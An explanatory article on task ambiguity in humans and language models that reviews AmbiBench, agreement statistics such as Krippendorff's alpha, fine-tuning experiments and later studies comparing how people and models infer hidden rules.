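# Measuring the effects of task ambiguity on humans and language models

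## What task ambiguity is and how its effects are measured

Task ambiguity is the situation in which the instructions and examples for a task fit more than one task. Suppose a person receives three sentences, each with a letter beside it, and has to work out how to label the ones that follow:

- The dog is in the meadow. X
- The duck is in the canyon. X
- The researcher is in the museum. Y

One rule that fits is "X if the sentence mentions an animal, Y otherwise". Another is "X if the sentence mentions an outdoor place, Y otherwise". Both rules reproduce all three letters, but they disagree on a fourth sentence, "The dog is in the museum", which is X under the animal rule and Y under the outdoor rule. Such a sentence is a disambiguating item, meaning one on which two candidate rules give different answers. Without its label, a person can only guess at the intended task, the one the list's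 author had in mind. So can a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built a test called AmbiBench from sentences like these and gave it to both people and language models.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) treats a task as any function $f$ from inputs to outputs. A list of labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ leaves as candidates every $f$ with $f(x_i) = y_i$ for all $i$, and an instruction narrows this set further. The examples never narrow it to one, because a function that labels them correctly and everything else at random also fits. So in practice, a task is ambiguous when more than one *plausible* candidate remains, and people and models may differ in what they treat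 as plausible. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who reports enjoying articles about tennis, and who might follow the professional circuit or want a better serve.

### Ambiguous inputs, missing information, vagueness and difficulty

Several other problems can be mistaken for task ambiguity because they also make people give different answers. One is an ambiguous input, where the task is clear but the item can be read in more than one way. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of deciding whom "her" refers to in the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". Asking the person who set the task would not help, because the answer depends on whose phone it was.

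The meaning of "underspecified" varies more between papers. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for requests that cannot succeed because they lack critical information, such as "Use the latest dataset" with no hint of which dataset or where it is. It distinguishes these from semantically ambiguous requests, which have several valid readings that each lead to a complete answer. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements that leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours open, which is very nearly the same as task ambiguity. In both senses, an underspecified instruction lacks information needed to determine what is wanted.

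Whether the gap matters depends on the situation. In *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen instructions for robots, "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous only when the room has more than one cup. Earlier conversation can also fill the gap, so the dataset leaves it out to keep its ambiguous instructions ambiguous.

A vague term has borderline cases. For example, the rule "X if the sentence mentions a vehicle" does not settle how to label "The judge is in the elevator", because it is unclear whether an elevator is a vehicle. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the elevator as a case on which people disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. The author of the rule may not have an answer either. The entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes absolute borderline cases, such as whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. No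 inquiry could settle these cases, so somebody has to stipulate an answer.

The line between vagueness and ambiguity is not clear. The cognitive science encyclopedia classes vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) begins from the fact that "ambiguous" can mean either doubtful or having several meanings. Task ambiguity fits the second sense, but a vague word in a labelling rule can make annotators disagree just as two competing rules would.

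A task can be difficult without being ambiguous. The instruction "X if the number is prime", applied to a twelve-digit number, has one reading and one right answer, but most people would get it wrong or give up.

It is hard to tell from labels alone whether annotators disagree because an item is ambiguous or because their opinions differ. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 paid annotators label 50 contentious items from each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. They hoped to find that people with different opinions disagreed with each other but repeated their own labels, while ambiguous items made people inconsistent with themselves as well. Annotators repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another annotator's 66.7% of the time. Two researchers then sorted the items into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward, but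 these categories were not significantly related to either kind of consistency. The researchers' agreement with each other on the sorting was also low, ranging from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect. The study was small, but it gives a good reason to create ambiguity on purpose, in a known amount, instead of diagnosing it from the labels.

### Origins in few-shot learning and shortcut learning

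Before the term was applied to language models, Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) used it in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* for a problem in few-shot learning, where a system learns a new task from a handful of examples. In one of their tests, the system was given five photographs of faces that shared three attributes and five that served as counterexamples. The task was always to recognise a pair of attributes, so three different pairs explained the photographs equally well. A standard method found only one pair each time. Their method drew several classifiers and covered 1.94 of the three pairs on average, with nearly the same accuracy (87.8%, compared with 89.0% for the standard method).

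In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a failure caused by an ambiguous task. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when position no longer depended on shape, because it had learned the positions. People usually sort such pictures by shape, but position fit the training pictures equally well. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, could not have learned this shortcut. When examples fit more than one rule, the rule a learner picks therefore depends on how the learner is built, and people and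 language models are very different learners.

### How a language model receives a task

A user can give a language model a task through an instruction, examples, or both. In-context examples are labelled examples placed in the prompt, the text the model continues. For the task at the start, the prompt would contain the three sentences with their letters, then a fourth sentence without a letter. The letter the model produces next is its answer. The model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, don't change, so whatever it infers about the task comes from the prompt alone.

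Suppose the label X marks either sentences that mention an animal or sentences that mention an outdoor place. If half of all sentences mention an animal, half mention an outdoor place, and the two features are independent, each labelled sentence has an even chance of ruling out one of the two rules. The probability that both rules still fit after $n$ sentences is $(1/2)^n$, which is one in eight after three sentences and about one in a thousand after ten. When features are correlated, as cows and grass are in photographs, both rules may still fit after many more examples.

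Human feedback training happens earlier and does change the weights. After a model has learned from raw text, its developer trains it further on people's demonstrations of good answers or their ratings of the model's answers, which makes the kind of answers people want more likely. This could plausibly teach a model to guess intentions, since a rater will tend to prefer the answer the user wanted over one that merely fits the words. Tamkin and colleagues suggest a more specific route. The demonstrations used to train OpenAI's 2022 models included some instructions that came with a few examples, and if some of those were ambiguous, the models had practice in resolving this kind of ambiguity.

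### The basic experiment

The experimenter writes two or more versions of a task that differ in how much they reveal about what is wanted, keeps the items the same, and compares what participants do. In one of Tamkin and colleagues' comparisons, the clear instruction is to give an X "if the sentence contains an animal", while the unclear one has "category withheld" in place of the animal. The rest of the task is built the same way in both versions, so a difference in behaviour comes from the missing word.

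The same comparison works with examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which a model saw pairs of numbers and had to pick one number from each new pair. The ambiguous prompts used examples such as "2 and 5 give 2" and "4 and 3 give 4", which fit both "pick the even number" and "pick the first number". The control prompts swapped the order in some examples, as in "3 and 4 give 4", which fits only the even-number rule. On the same new pairs, the model picked the even number 94% of the time after the control examples and 0% of the time after the ambiguous ones. The paper counts the 0% as failure, but it seems fairer to call it a preference. The control condition shows that the model could do the even-number task, and measurements of its internal activity showed that the ambiguous examples activated the components for the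 first-number rule, which fits those examples just as well.

A prompt that reveals more about a task is usually also longer, and length has effects of its own. Yang and colleagues found that models follow each stated requirement less reliably as the number of stated requirements grows. Their main design controls for this by drawing up 20 requirements for each of three tasks and stating ten in each prompt, rotated so that every requirement appears equally often. Each requirement is therefore present in some prompts of ten and absent from others.

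Studies of ambiguity also need to control for task difficulty. Pu and colleagues began with tasks that models could already do, or at least make good progress on, when the instructions were complete. From a collection of real software repairs, they kept only tasks that each of three reference models had solved at least once in three attempts, and then removed information from the instructions. If a model fails the shortened version, the missing information is the likely reason. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds information instead. It rewrites the instructions of existing tasks for agents (programs, here built on language models, that operate a computer) to make the criteria for success explicit, and finds that more tasks become reliably solvable than stop being so. This is useful evidence, but a rewrite can also make a task easier for reasons unrelated to ambiguity,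 for instance by hinting at a method.

### Success, questions and agreement

The most obvious thing to compare is success at the intended task: the share of answers that match it. This number depends on the test items as much as on the participant. Let $d$ be the share of test items that are disambiguating, and let $p$ be the probability that a participant adopts the intended rule out of two candidates. If the participant then applies the chosen rule without slips, and each item has two possible labels, expected accuracy is

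$$1 - d(1 - p).$$

If one item in ten is disambiguating, a participant who always follows the wrong rule still scores 90%, which is how the star-and-moon network could look competent. If every item is disambiguating, that participant scores zero, and participants who choose a rule at random average 50%. When the task gives no reason to prefer either rule, an average well above 50% shows that participants tend to favor the same rule as the task's author, not that they are skilled at the task.

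People at work can also ask whoever gave them the task to clarify it. An experiment can offer this option and record who uses it and when. It has to include clear versions of the tasks too, since a participant who asks every time would look flawless on the unclear ones. Pu and colleagues note that questions also cause interruptions and delays, and reduce trust when an assistant asks too many. They report how much success a model gains per question.

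Agreement among participants can be measured without an intended task, so it is the usual measure when nobody can say for certain what the right label is, as when coders sort political speeches using a codebook of written definitions and labelling rules. But people can agree on the wrong rule, as ten copies of the model that never picked the even number would.

### Krippendorff's alpha and Gini impurity

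Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label, is hard to interpret because some of it would happen by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for that. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For simple labels such as X and Y, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is the share of pairs of labels on the same item that differ. $D_e$ is the share that would differ if one drew the pairs at random from all the labels in the study, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. In Krippendorff's example, two observers agree on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095.

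Gini impurity measures annotator disagreement on a single item. If a share $p$ of annotators choose one of two labels, the impurity is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when they split evenly. A three-to-one split gives 0.375.

In the following invented table, four annotators have seen only the three labelled sentences given at the start. Ana and Bo have settled on the animal rule, while Cem and Dee have settled on the outdoor rule.

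| Sentence | Ana | Bo | Cem | Dee | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The horse is in the valley | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| The worm is in the garden | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| The judge is in the office | Y | Y | Y | Y | 0 |
| The pilot is in the kitchen | Y | Y | Y | Y | 0 |
| The horse is in the kitchen | X | X | Y | Y | 0.5 |
| The judge is in the valley | Y | Y | X | X | 0.5 |

Four annotators give six pairs of labels per sentence. Four of the six pairs differ on each of the last two sentences, and none differ on the others, so $D_o = 8/36 = 0.222$. The table has 12 X's and 12 Y's, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability $D_e = (2 \times 12 \times 12)/(24 \times 23) = 0.522$. Alpha is $1 - 0.222/0.522$, or about 0.57.

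Unlike alpha, Gini impurity identifies the two disambiguating sentences. Alpha also doesn't show that Ana and Bo agree perfectly, as do Cem and Dee. Four careless annotators following a single rule could produce the same alpha of 0.57. An experimenter can change the instructions and see whether alpha changes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did this with one unclear codebook in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. After they clarified the codebook, alpha among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

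### When one label is rare

Alpha and raw agreement can differ widely. If two annotators answer yes or no about 100 texts and disagree on eight of them, their raw agreement is 92%, but their alpha can be much lower.

| | Both yes | Both no | Differ | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is common | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 |
| "Yes" is rare, one shared | 1 | 91 | 8 | 92% | 0.16 |
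| "Yes" is rare, none shared | 0 | 92 | 8 | 92% | −0.04 |

$D_e$ explains this. When half of all labels are "yes", two random labels differ about 50% of the time, so 8% observed disagreement is very good. In the middle row, only 5% of labels are "yes", so two random labels differ just 9.5% of the time and 8% is hardly better than chance. The annotators there agree on many "no" labels but almost never on a "yes". Alpha is also unstable when counts are small. The last two rows differ by a single text that both annotators labeled "yes", and alpha changes by 0.2.

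This happens regularly in real studies. Nakamura and colleagues had three coders label 100 texts for each of 14 published political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and raw agreement exceeded 85% while alpha stayed below 0.45. The two measures can also rank studies in opposite orders. Coders agreed 90% of the time about commercial issues and 72% of the time about gun control, yet alpha was lower for commercial issues (0.37 against 0.41).

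Researchers disagree about which agreement figure should be the main one. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how to assess students' research proposals and peer reviews, gives priority to raw agreement, weighted by the size of each disagreement, and uses alpha to flag problems. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) bases the choice on the task. A shared "no" is informative when the task includes certifying that something is absent, but much less so when the challenge is to spot the occasional "yes". The paper recommends reporting how common each label is and examining agreement on positive and negative cases separately. In the invented example, of all the "yes" labels given by either annotator, the other annotator matched 92 out of 100 in the top row and 2 out of 10 in the middle row.

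## AmbiBench: people and models identify a hidden classification rule

AmbiBench allows an unusually direct comparison of people and language models because both read the same short sentences and answered with the same two letters. Tamkin and colleagues kept the test as simple as possible to control how much ambiguity each prompt contained. They ran two experiments, one testing whether participants could use an instruction that names the category behind the letters, and the other testing whether they could work out the category from examples alone.

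### Six rules in three pairs

A program wrote the sentences from three templates. Every sentence has two features that could decide its letter, so each template supports two rules.

| Example sentence | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| The bear is in the museum | human or animal | indoor or outdoor place |
| She is in the museum with the rabbi | "he" or "she" | religious or secular leader |
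| Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio | proper or common noun | negated or not |

The program picked one of two values for each feature independently, with even odds, and then filled the slots from short word lists. The first template has ten professions, ten animals, ten indoor places and ten outdoor places, which makes 400 different sentences. The program also randomly chose the intended rule and which letter stood for which value. Tamkin and colleagues left out rules about capital letters and full stops because language models read text in chunks of several characters and might find such details harder to detect than people do.

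The prompts came in two layouts. One put an arrow before each letter, and the other marked sentences with "Q" and letters with "A". The main scores are averages over both.

The models all date from 2022 or earlier. OpenAI's plain models, from smallest to largest, were ada, babbage, curie (6.7 billion weights) and davinci (175 billion). OpenAI also offered versions trained with human feedback, the most capable of which were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The other two models were AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo, about as large as davinci, and T0++, a smaller model fine-tuned on a large collection of task instructions.

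The human participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for paid studies, and earned $12 to $13 an hour. They typed their answers into a box because a choice between two buttons would have revealed the possible answers. Each person took part once and saw one prompt, so nobody could use what they learned from one prompt on another. Unlike the models, the participants also got a few lines of guidance, with an instruction to continue the pattern and a warning that some information might be missing on purpose. In pilot runs without this guidance, confused participants had quit.

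### Naming or withholding the category

In the first experiment, each prompt had an instruction, two labelled sentences and a third sentence to label. The labelled sentences always fit two possible rules. In one prompt, "The hawk is in the canyon" was labelled X, "The director is in the museum" was labelled Y, and the third sentence was "The hiker is in the meadow". The correct label is X if the rule depends on the place and Y if it depends on the subject, so only the instruction could show which was right. Each model received 720 prompts in which the instruction named the category and 720 in which it didn't. Thirty-three people each answered one prompt that named the category, and 51 each answered one that didn't.

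When the instruction named the category, people scored 100% on five of the six rules. The two best feedback-trained models came close, and all the others did poorly, including the plain davinci and Jurassic-1 Jumbo. The paper gives these results only as charts. Only five or six of the 33 participants were tested on each rule, so the human score on any one rule is imprecise, but the six scores together leave little doubt that people can follow such an instruction. The introduction says that the largest feedback-trained models "match or outperform" people under every specification tested, but the abstract's "approach or exceed" is more accurate for this condition.

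With the category withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%. Anyone who answers X or Y will get this score on average, because the two rules always give opposite letters for the third sentence and the program picked the intended rule by chance. This is true even of someone who always sorts by place, so the score is not evidence that participants chose at random, which is how Tamkin and colleagues explain it. Some plain models scored below 50% because they answered with other letters, such as Z. So this condition mainly tests whether a participant has understood the format. Replacing the bracketed "category withheld" with the invented word "wug" made almost no difference to the two models tested with it.

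People scored 100% on the negation rule even though nothing had told them to look for negation. The score comes from only eight or nine people, but if they had all been guessing, the chance of a perfect score on at least one of the six rules would have been about 2%. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people in a way that it does not to models. The score reflects a preference for negation rather than skill, because a negation prompt looks exactly like a proper-noun prompt when the category is withheld. People who always go by the negation should therefore score close to zero when the proper noun determines the answer.

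### Learning the rule from twenty sentences

The second experiment always withheld the category and gave participants up to twenty sentences to infer it from. Ninety-six people, 16 for each rule, labelled the sentences one at a time and saw the correct letter after each answer. The models received all twenty labelled sentences in one prompt, and the researchers measured the probability the models gave the correct letter at each position. This is equivalent to asking twenty times, because these models predict each letter only from the text before it. The two features now varied freely, so evidence for which one determined the label built up over the sentences.

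The best model, text-davinci-002, clearly outperformed the human participants, which surprised Tamkin and colleagues. Text-davinci-003 also clearly outperformed the participants. People did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie, which did better than the remaining OpenAI models. T0++ answered with nouns when the prompt used arrows and performed near chance in the other layout.

Size alone did not help, since curie consistently beat davinci, a model 26 times as large. Human feedback training alone did not help either, since it made curie worse, though it made davinci much better. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that a model needed both. They also checked whether the weaker models had simply misunderstood the format, but even the smallest ones reliably produced an X or a Y by the end of the twenty sentences.

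The conclusion about size and feedback is less secure than the scores. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its feedback-trained models, and the paper's appendix notes that they may have differed from the plain models in size and training data. It is also unclear which kind of feedback mattered. In the abstract published with the conference version, Tamkin and colleagues credit reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from a score based on people's ratings. In the full paper, they refer more loosely to training with human feedback data, which included people's demonstrations and highly rated model outputs. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these factors.

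### What an ideal learner would score

Nobody can score 100% from the start, because the first sentences do not contain enough information. The best possible score can be worked out from the design. For a learner who knows what X would stand for under each rule, the probability that both rules still fit after $n$ labelled sentences is $(1/2)^n$, as in the earlier calculation. AmbiBench doubles it, because the program also picks the letters at random. If the animal rule is the intended one, the outdoor rule survives when every animal was outdoors and every human indoors, and also when it was the other way round. So for $n \geq 1$

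$$P(\text{both rules fit}) = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

The first sentence can't distinguish the two rules, because it only shows what a letter might mean. After five sentences, there is a 1/16 chance that both rules still fit.

A learner can often answer correctly even then. The two surviving rules agree on half of all new sentences, and on those the learner is certain to be right. On the other half, it has to guess and is right half the time. It therefore loses a quarter of a point, on average, whenever both rules survive, and its expected accuracy on the next sentence is

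$$1 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2^{1-n} = 1 - 2^{-n-1}.$$

The formula also holds before the first sentence, where it gives 50%.

Tamkin and colleagues plot their results against what they call a Bayesian oracle. They say it answers perfectly once the examples have settled the rule and "performs at chance otherwise". That would make its accuracy $1 - 2^{-n}$ from the first labelled sentence on. Until the rule is settled, it guesses even when both rules give a new sentence the same label, so it is always one sentence behind the ideal learner.

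| Labelled sentences seen | Both rules still fit | Ideal learner | Oracle as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.95% | 99.9% |

Over all twenty sentences, the ideal learner makes one mistake on average and the oracle makes one and a half, so the oracle is not quite an upper limit. The models and the people all fell well short of the oracle, and the people scored below the best models.

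The timing of a participant's mistakes also matters, because after ten sentences only one sequence in 512 still fits both rules. Errors made that late come almost entirely from failing to notice the rule, forgetting it, or misapplying it, rather than from ambiguity. The experiment therefore tests how participants handle task ambiguity in the first few sentences, while its second half tests ordinary rule learning.

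The comparison with the ideal learner is unfair, however, because it knows that exactly two features could matter, which nobody told the people or the models. A person might also consider the length of the sentence or whether the place charges admission. If a learner considers $K$ features, all evenly split and independent, the expected number of wrong rules that still fit after $n$ sentences is $(K-1) \times 2^{1-n}$. With 17 candidates, an average of one wrong rule still fits after five sentences, and the average falls to 1/16 after nine. A perfectly rational participant who considered that many features would therefore lag several sentences behind the ideal curve.

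### Fine-tuning on ambiguous examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of chosen examples. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's feedback-trained models succeeded because of this kind of training. To test this, they fine-tuned the plain davinci model on 272 ambiguous AmbiBench prompts, 68 for each of four of the six rules. Each prompt contained between four and twenty labelled sentences. They then tested the model on 240 prompts from the two remaining rules, and repeated the procedure so that each pair of rules served once as the unseen pair.

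The fine-tuned davinci caught up with text-davinci-002 on all three unseen pairs. It appeared to do better over the first eight sentences, where handling ambiguity well should matter most.

A control experiment used the same kinds of sentences but removed the ambiguity by varying only one feature within each prompt. For example, the places might be indoors or outdoors while every subject was human, which leaves one obvious rule. Davinci did not improve at all after fine-tuning on these prompts. Learning the layout, the two letters or the style of the sentences therefore can't alone explain the first result, since the control prompts taught all of those. Memorised answers can't explain it either, because neither of the test rules appeared in the model's training.

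The control doesn't show how general the new ability is. All six rules have the same structure, in which two features vary and one of them decides the letter. A model could learn only to find the two features that change and check which one matches the letters. It might then be no better at a task with five plausible readings, or one whose candidate rules are less clearly separated. The experiment does show that practice with ambiguous examples is enough to produce the improvement. That makes the suspicion about OpenAI's training data plausible, but something else in that training could have had the same effect.

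### A storage command with two readings

In an appendix, Tamkin and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a company uses a language model to write commands for Amazon's cloud service. The prompt had two example requests to create a "bucket", a container for stored files, one for Sato Tamotsu and one for Yuki Hashimoto. Both commands put the bucket in an Amazon data region in Japan. The next request was for somebody with a white American, Greek or Indian name. It was unclear from the examples whether the company keeps all of its buckets in Japan or puts each one near the person it is for.

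The model, text-davinci-002, switched between the two readings depending on the name. It moved buckets out of Japan, usually to regions in the United States or Europe, far more often for white American names than for Greek or Indian ones. When the researchers added one more example, in which a person with a name of a given origin had a bucket in Japan, the model almost always kept buckets in Japan for other names of that origin.

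As with the hawk and the director, one more example would resolve the ambiguity here. But no program ensured that the employee's examples were informative, and the employee has no reason to suspect a problem. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the region could easily go unnoticed in a long command with many settings. The test used only one model, ten names from each group and no human participants, so it can't show whether a new employee would have made the same assumption.

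### How strong is the claim that models beat people?

The claim rests on the twenty-sentence experiment, since people did better than the models when the instruction named the category. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the models "superhuman", noting that the participants may have been tired or distracted and were only one sample of humanity.

Fatigue seems unlikely to explain much. Most participants spent four to eight minutes on the task, or about 12 to 24 seconds per sentence, and many left thoughtful comments. People can also stay accurate in much longer experiments. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) gave participants up to 75 visual puzzles, each with its own hidden rule, in sessions of up to two hours, and found only a slight decline in accuracy. In a replication of a classic category-learning experiment,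 described in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), participants could complete up to 400 trials for one rule.

Lapses of attention are a better candidate, since there is some evidence that people who get a rule wrong have often overlooked part of what they were shown. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles of the same kind as Ahn's. For each wrong answer, they searched for a small program that would produce it, and they found one for about half of the attempts. Of the attempts they could explain, 20.9% matched a rule that fit only some of the examples, and just 1.7% matched a rule that fit all of the examples but was not the intended one. The 1.7% is probably too low, because the search started from the correct program and changed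 a few lines, so it would miss very different valid rules. Even so, the result suggests that most human errors in such tasks are not reasonable answers to an ambiguous question. LeGris and colleagues found similar patterns in the errors of AI reasoning models.

The choice of participants could matter more. Ahn and colleagues gave their puzzles to two groups. Forty people recruited through a university job board and supervised over video by an experimenter solved about 90% of them, while 220 online workers solved about 80%. The gap isn't purely due to who took part, because the two groups used different interfaces and the online workers had to switch screens to look at the examples. But it shows that measured human accuracy on the same puzzles can differ by ten points for reasons unrelated to human ability in general. AmbiBench had a single group of 96 online participants. If 80% of them label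 a given sentence correctly, the margin of error is about eight points in either direction, and that doesn't account for how well they represent people in general.

The models may also have had more practice than the people. Tamkin and colleagues used a new participant for each prompt so that people wouldn't learn across prompts, which makes sense when comparing them with a model whose weights stay fixed. But the fine-tuned davinci was trained on 272 prompts of the same type, and text-davinci-002 may have been trained on something similar. A fairer comparison for either model would be with people who have done a few practice rounds and know that one of two features decides the letter, but Tamkin and colleagues did not test such a group.

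AmbiBench is also limited to two very simple candidate rules, which may affect the result. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested models on 112 rules from a 2016 experiment. People in that experiment learned the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy" by sorting coloured shapes, with feedback after each set. Some rules concern only the object itself ("blue or small"), while others depend on the objects around it ("the only blue object"). Each model saw the same lists of about 75 objects as the people, described in words. An average of 22 people had worked through each list. The table gives accuracy over the last quarter of each list, when the rule should be easiest to apply.

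| | Rules about the object itself | Rules that involve other objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

On rules of the first kind, which most resemble AmbiBench's, both models did better than the average person. On the others, people did better than GPT-4 and about as well as Gemma 7B. Gemma has only about seven billion weights, and Loo and colleagues ran it as a plain text-completion model, not a chat model. So the combination of large size and human feedback training, which seemed necessary in 2022, was not necessary for a later model on a similar task.

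People can still have the advantage when examples are very scarce. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people and models on the number game, in which a player sees one or more numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges which others belong. People could generalise from a single number, while models needed more. The models also relied more on mathematical rules, whereas people switched flexibly between rules and similarity.

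These results support a fairly narrow version of the claim, that the best models of 2022 learned simple rules with two candidates faster than an online sample of unpractised people.

### Putting the rule into words

A user might want to check which task a model has inferred before relying on its answers. Tamkin and colleagues tried this by asking the two best models to name the withheld category after the twenty sentences. The models sometimes named it correctly, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other four rules despite labelling the sentences well. Part of the difficulty was the wording of the question. When asked directly, text-davinci-003 often replied that it could not answer without further context, so the researchers asked for its "best guess" instead.

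GPT-4 had a milder form of the same problem. Loo and colleagues asked it to state its rule each time it labelled a set of objects. For rules about the object itself, its labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time, so the statements were a good guide to its behaviour. But by the end of the list, its stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. It could label most objects correctly with a long-winded approximation, such as "small triangle or rectangle" when the true rule was "blue or small". Loo and colleagues have no comparable figures for people, because the researchers in the 2016 study found their participants' descriptions too vague to analyse.

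*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested both people and models on text games in which players can do well by working out hidden rules. Players who were better at stating the rules also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people. A model's description of a task is therefore useful evidence of what it has inferred, though weaker evidence than a person's description.

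### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of AmbiBench with models from 2025 or 2026, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. Later studies have tested parts of the same ability, usually without human participants.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) includes the experiment closest in design. It used two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the larger with 235 billion weights. The prompts contained two, four or eight examples, drawn from either an ambiguous set or one that identified the task, and the test questions were the same in both conditions. On both tasks, the identifying examples led to higher accuracy, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples. One would expect this of a sensible learner, because eight examples that all fit two rules give no more information about which rule is intended than two such examples do.

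*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) provides a better test of how close current models come to an ideal learner. The models had to estimate a hidden average from a verbal description and a few examples. The examples were numbers scattered around the average with a standard deviation of 60. The description stated roughly where the average lay, for instance near 510 with a standard deviation of 10. An ideal learner weights each source by its precision (one over its variance), so this description should count as much as $60^2/10^2 = 36$ examples. Nguyen and colleagues measured how many extra examples the description was actually worth to each model.

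How much the models gained from the description depended on whether they could reason, meaning write out intermediate steps before answering. Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the ideal value from the description. With reasoning, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as accurately as the ideal learner. The ideal learner's typical error was 9.4, and theirs were within 0.3 of that.

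In a harder version, the prompt included a warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong. The learner then had to use the examples to decide whether to trust the description, much like choosing between two rules. A reliable description had been worth about 35 examples to the ideal learner, but this one was worth 5. It was also worth 5 examples to GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 when they used reasoning, but only about 1 when they did not.

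The best models can therefore now do the calculation that every participant in AmbiBench fell short of, at least when the prompt includes all the probabilities. An AmbiBench prompt includes neither the probabilities nor the number of possible rules, so a learner has to supply its own list of candidate rules before it can calculate anything.

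## Irrelevant and misleading instructions given to people and models

AmbiBench's unclear instructions left out the key word. Instructions can also be irrelevant to the task, or misleading because they describe a different task from the one the experimenter intends. Experiments with such instructions test whether people and models follow them literally, and what they do when the instructions don't help.

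### Models that did well with bad prompts

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text gives good reason to accept another. For instance, a news item that calls Milan the home of La Scala supports the sentence "La Scala is in Milan". They wrote more than 30 prompts that combined the two texts in different ways. Some prompts asked the right question, such as whether the first text justifies the second, while others asked a different one, such as whether the passage was sports news. Others put an unrelated remark about fish stock between the texts, and a few added nothing.

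The models learned from up to 256 labelled examples. The researchers put GPT-3's examples in its prompt and trained the other models' weights on theirs. The models did as well with the unrelated remarks as with the right question, however many examples they had. Misleading questions made some models perform worse but not others, and most models did far worse when no wording linked the two texts.

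Without any examples, most models scored barely above chance. The exception was a family of models trained on many written task instructions, the largest of which, T0++, was later tested on AmbiBench. T0++ was the only model whose scores differed significantly between proper prompts and every kind of bad one. Yet it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether a text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper questions. All the texts were grammatical, so a model that judged the grammar would have given the same answer every time and scored 52.7%. When a remark about Middle English replaced the question, T0++ scored 72%, and Webson and Pavlick found it "difficult to imagine a human scoring" that well.

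The answer words mattered more than the instruction. In one model, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy after 32 examples by 22.2 percentage points. Many models struggled to reach 60% accuracy after 64 examples when the answers were arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog". Webson and Pavlick had some human data for this comparison, from a 2017 study in which adults reached 60% within 18 trials on an arbitrary pairing of shapes with quantities.

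They concluded that the results cast major doubt on whether models understand instructions as people do. The models can't simply have ignored the prompts, because then the texts alone would have worked as well as the texts with prompts. But labelled examples reveal a lot about a task, and a sensible person who had seen 32 of them would also disregard an irrelevant instruction about fish stock. The scores without examples are therefore better evidence of how a model reads an instruction.

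### The untested premise about people

These scores show a difference between models and people only if people would do much worse with a bad instruction than with a good one. Webson and Pavlick assumed this from intuition and did not test their prompts on people. If people also do well after reading an irrelevant instruction, a model that does the same is not behaving strangely.

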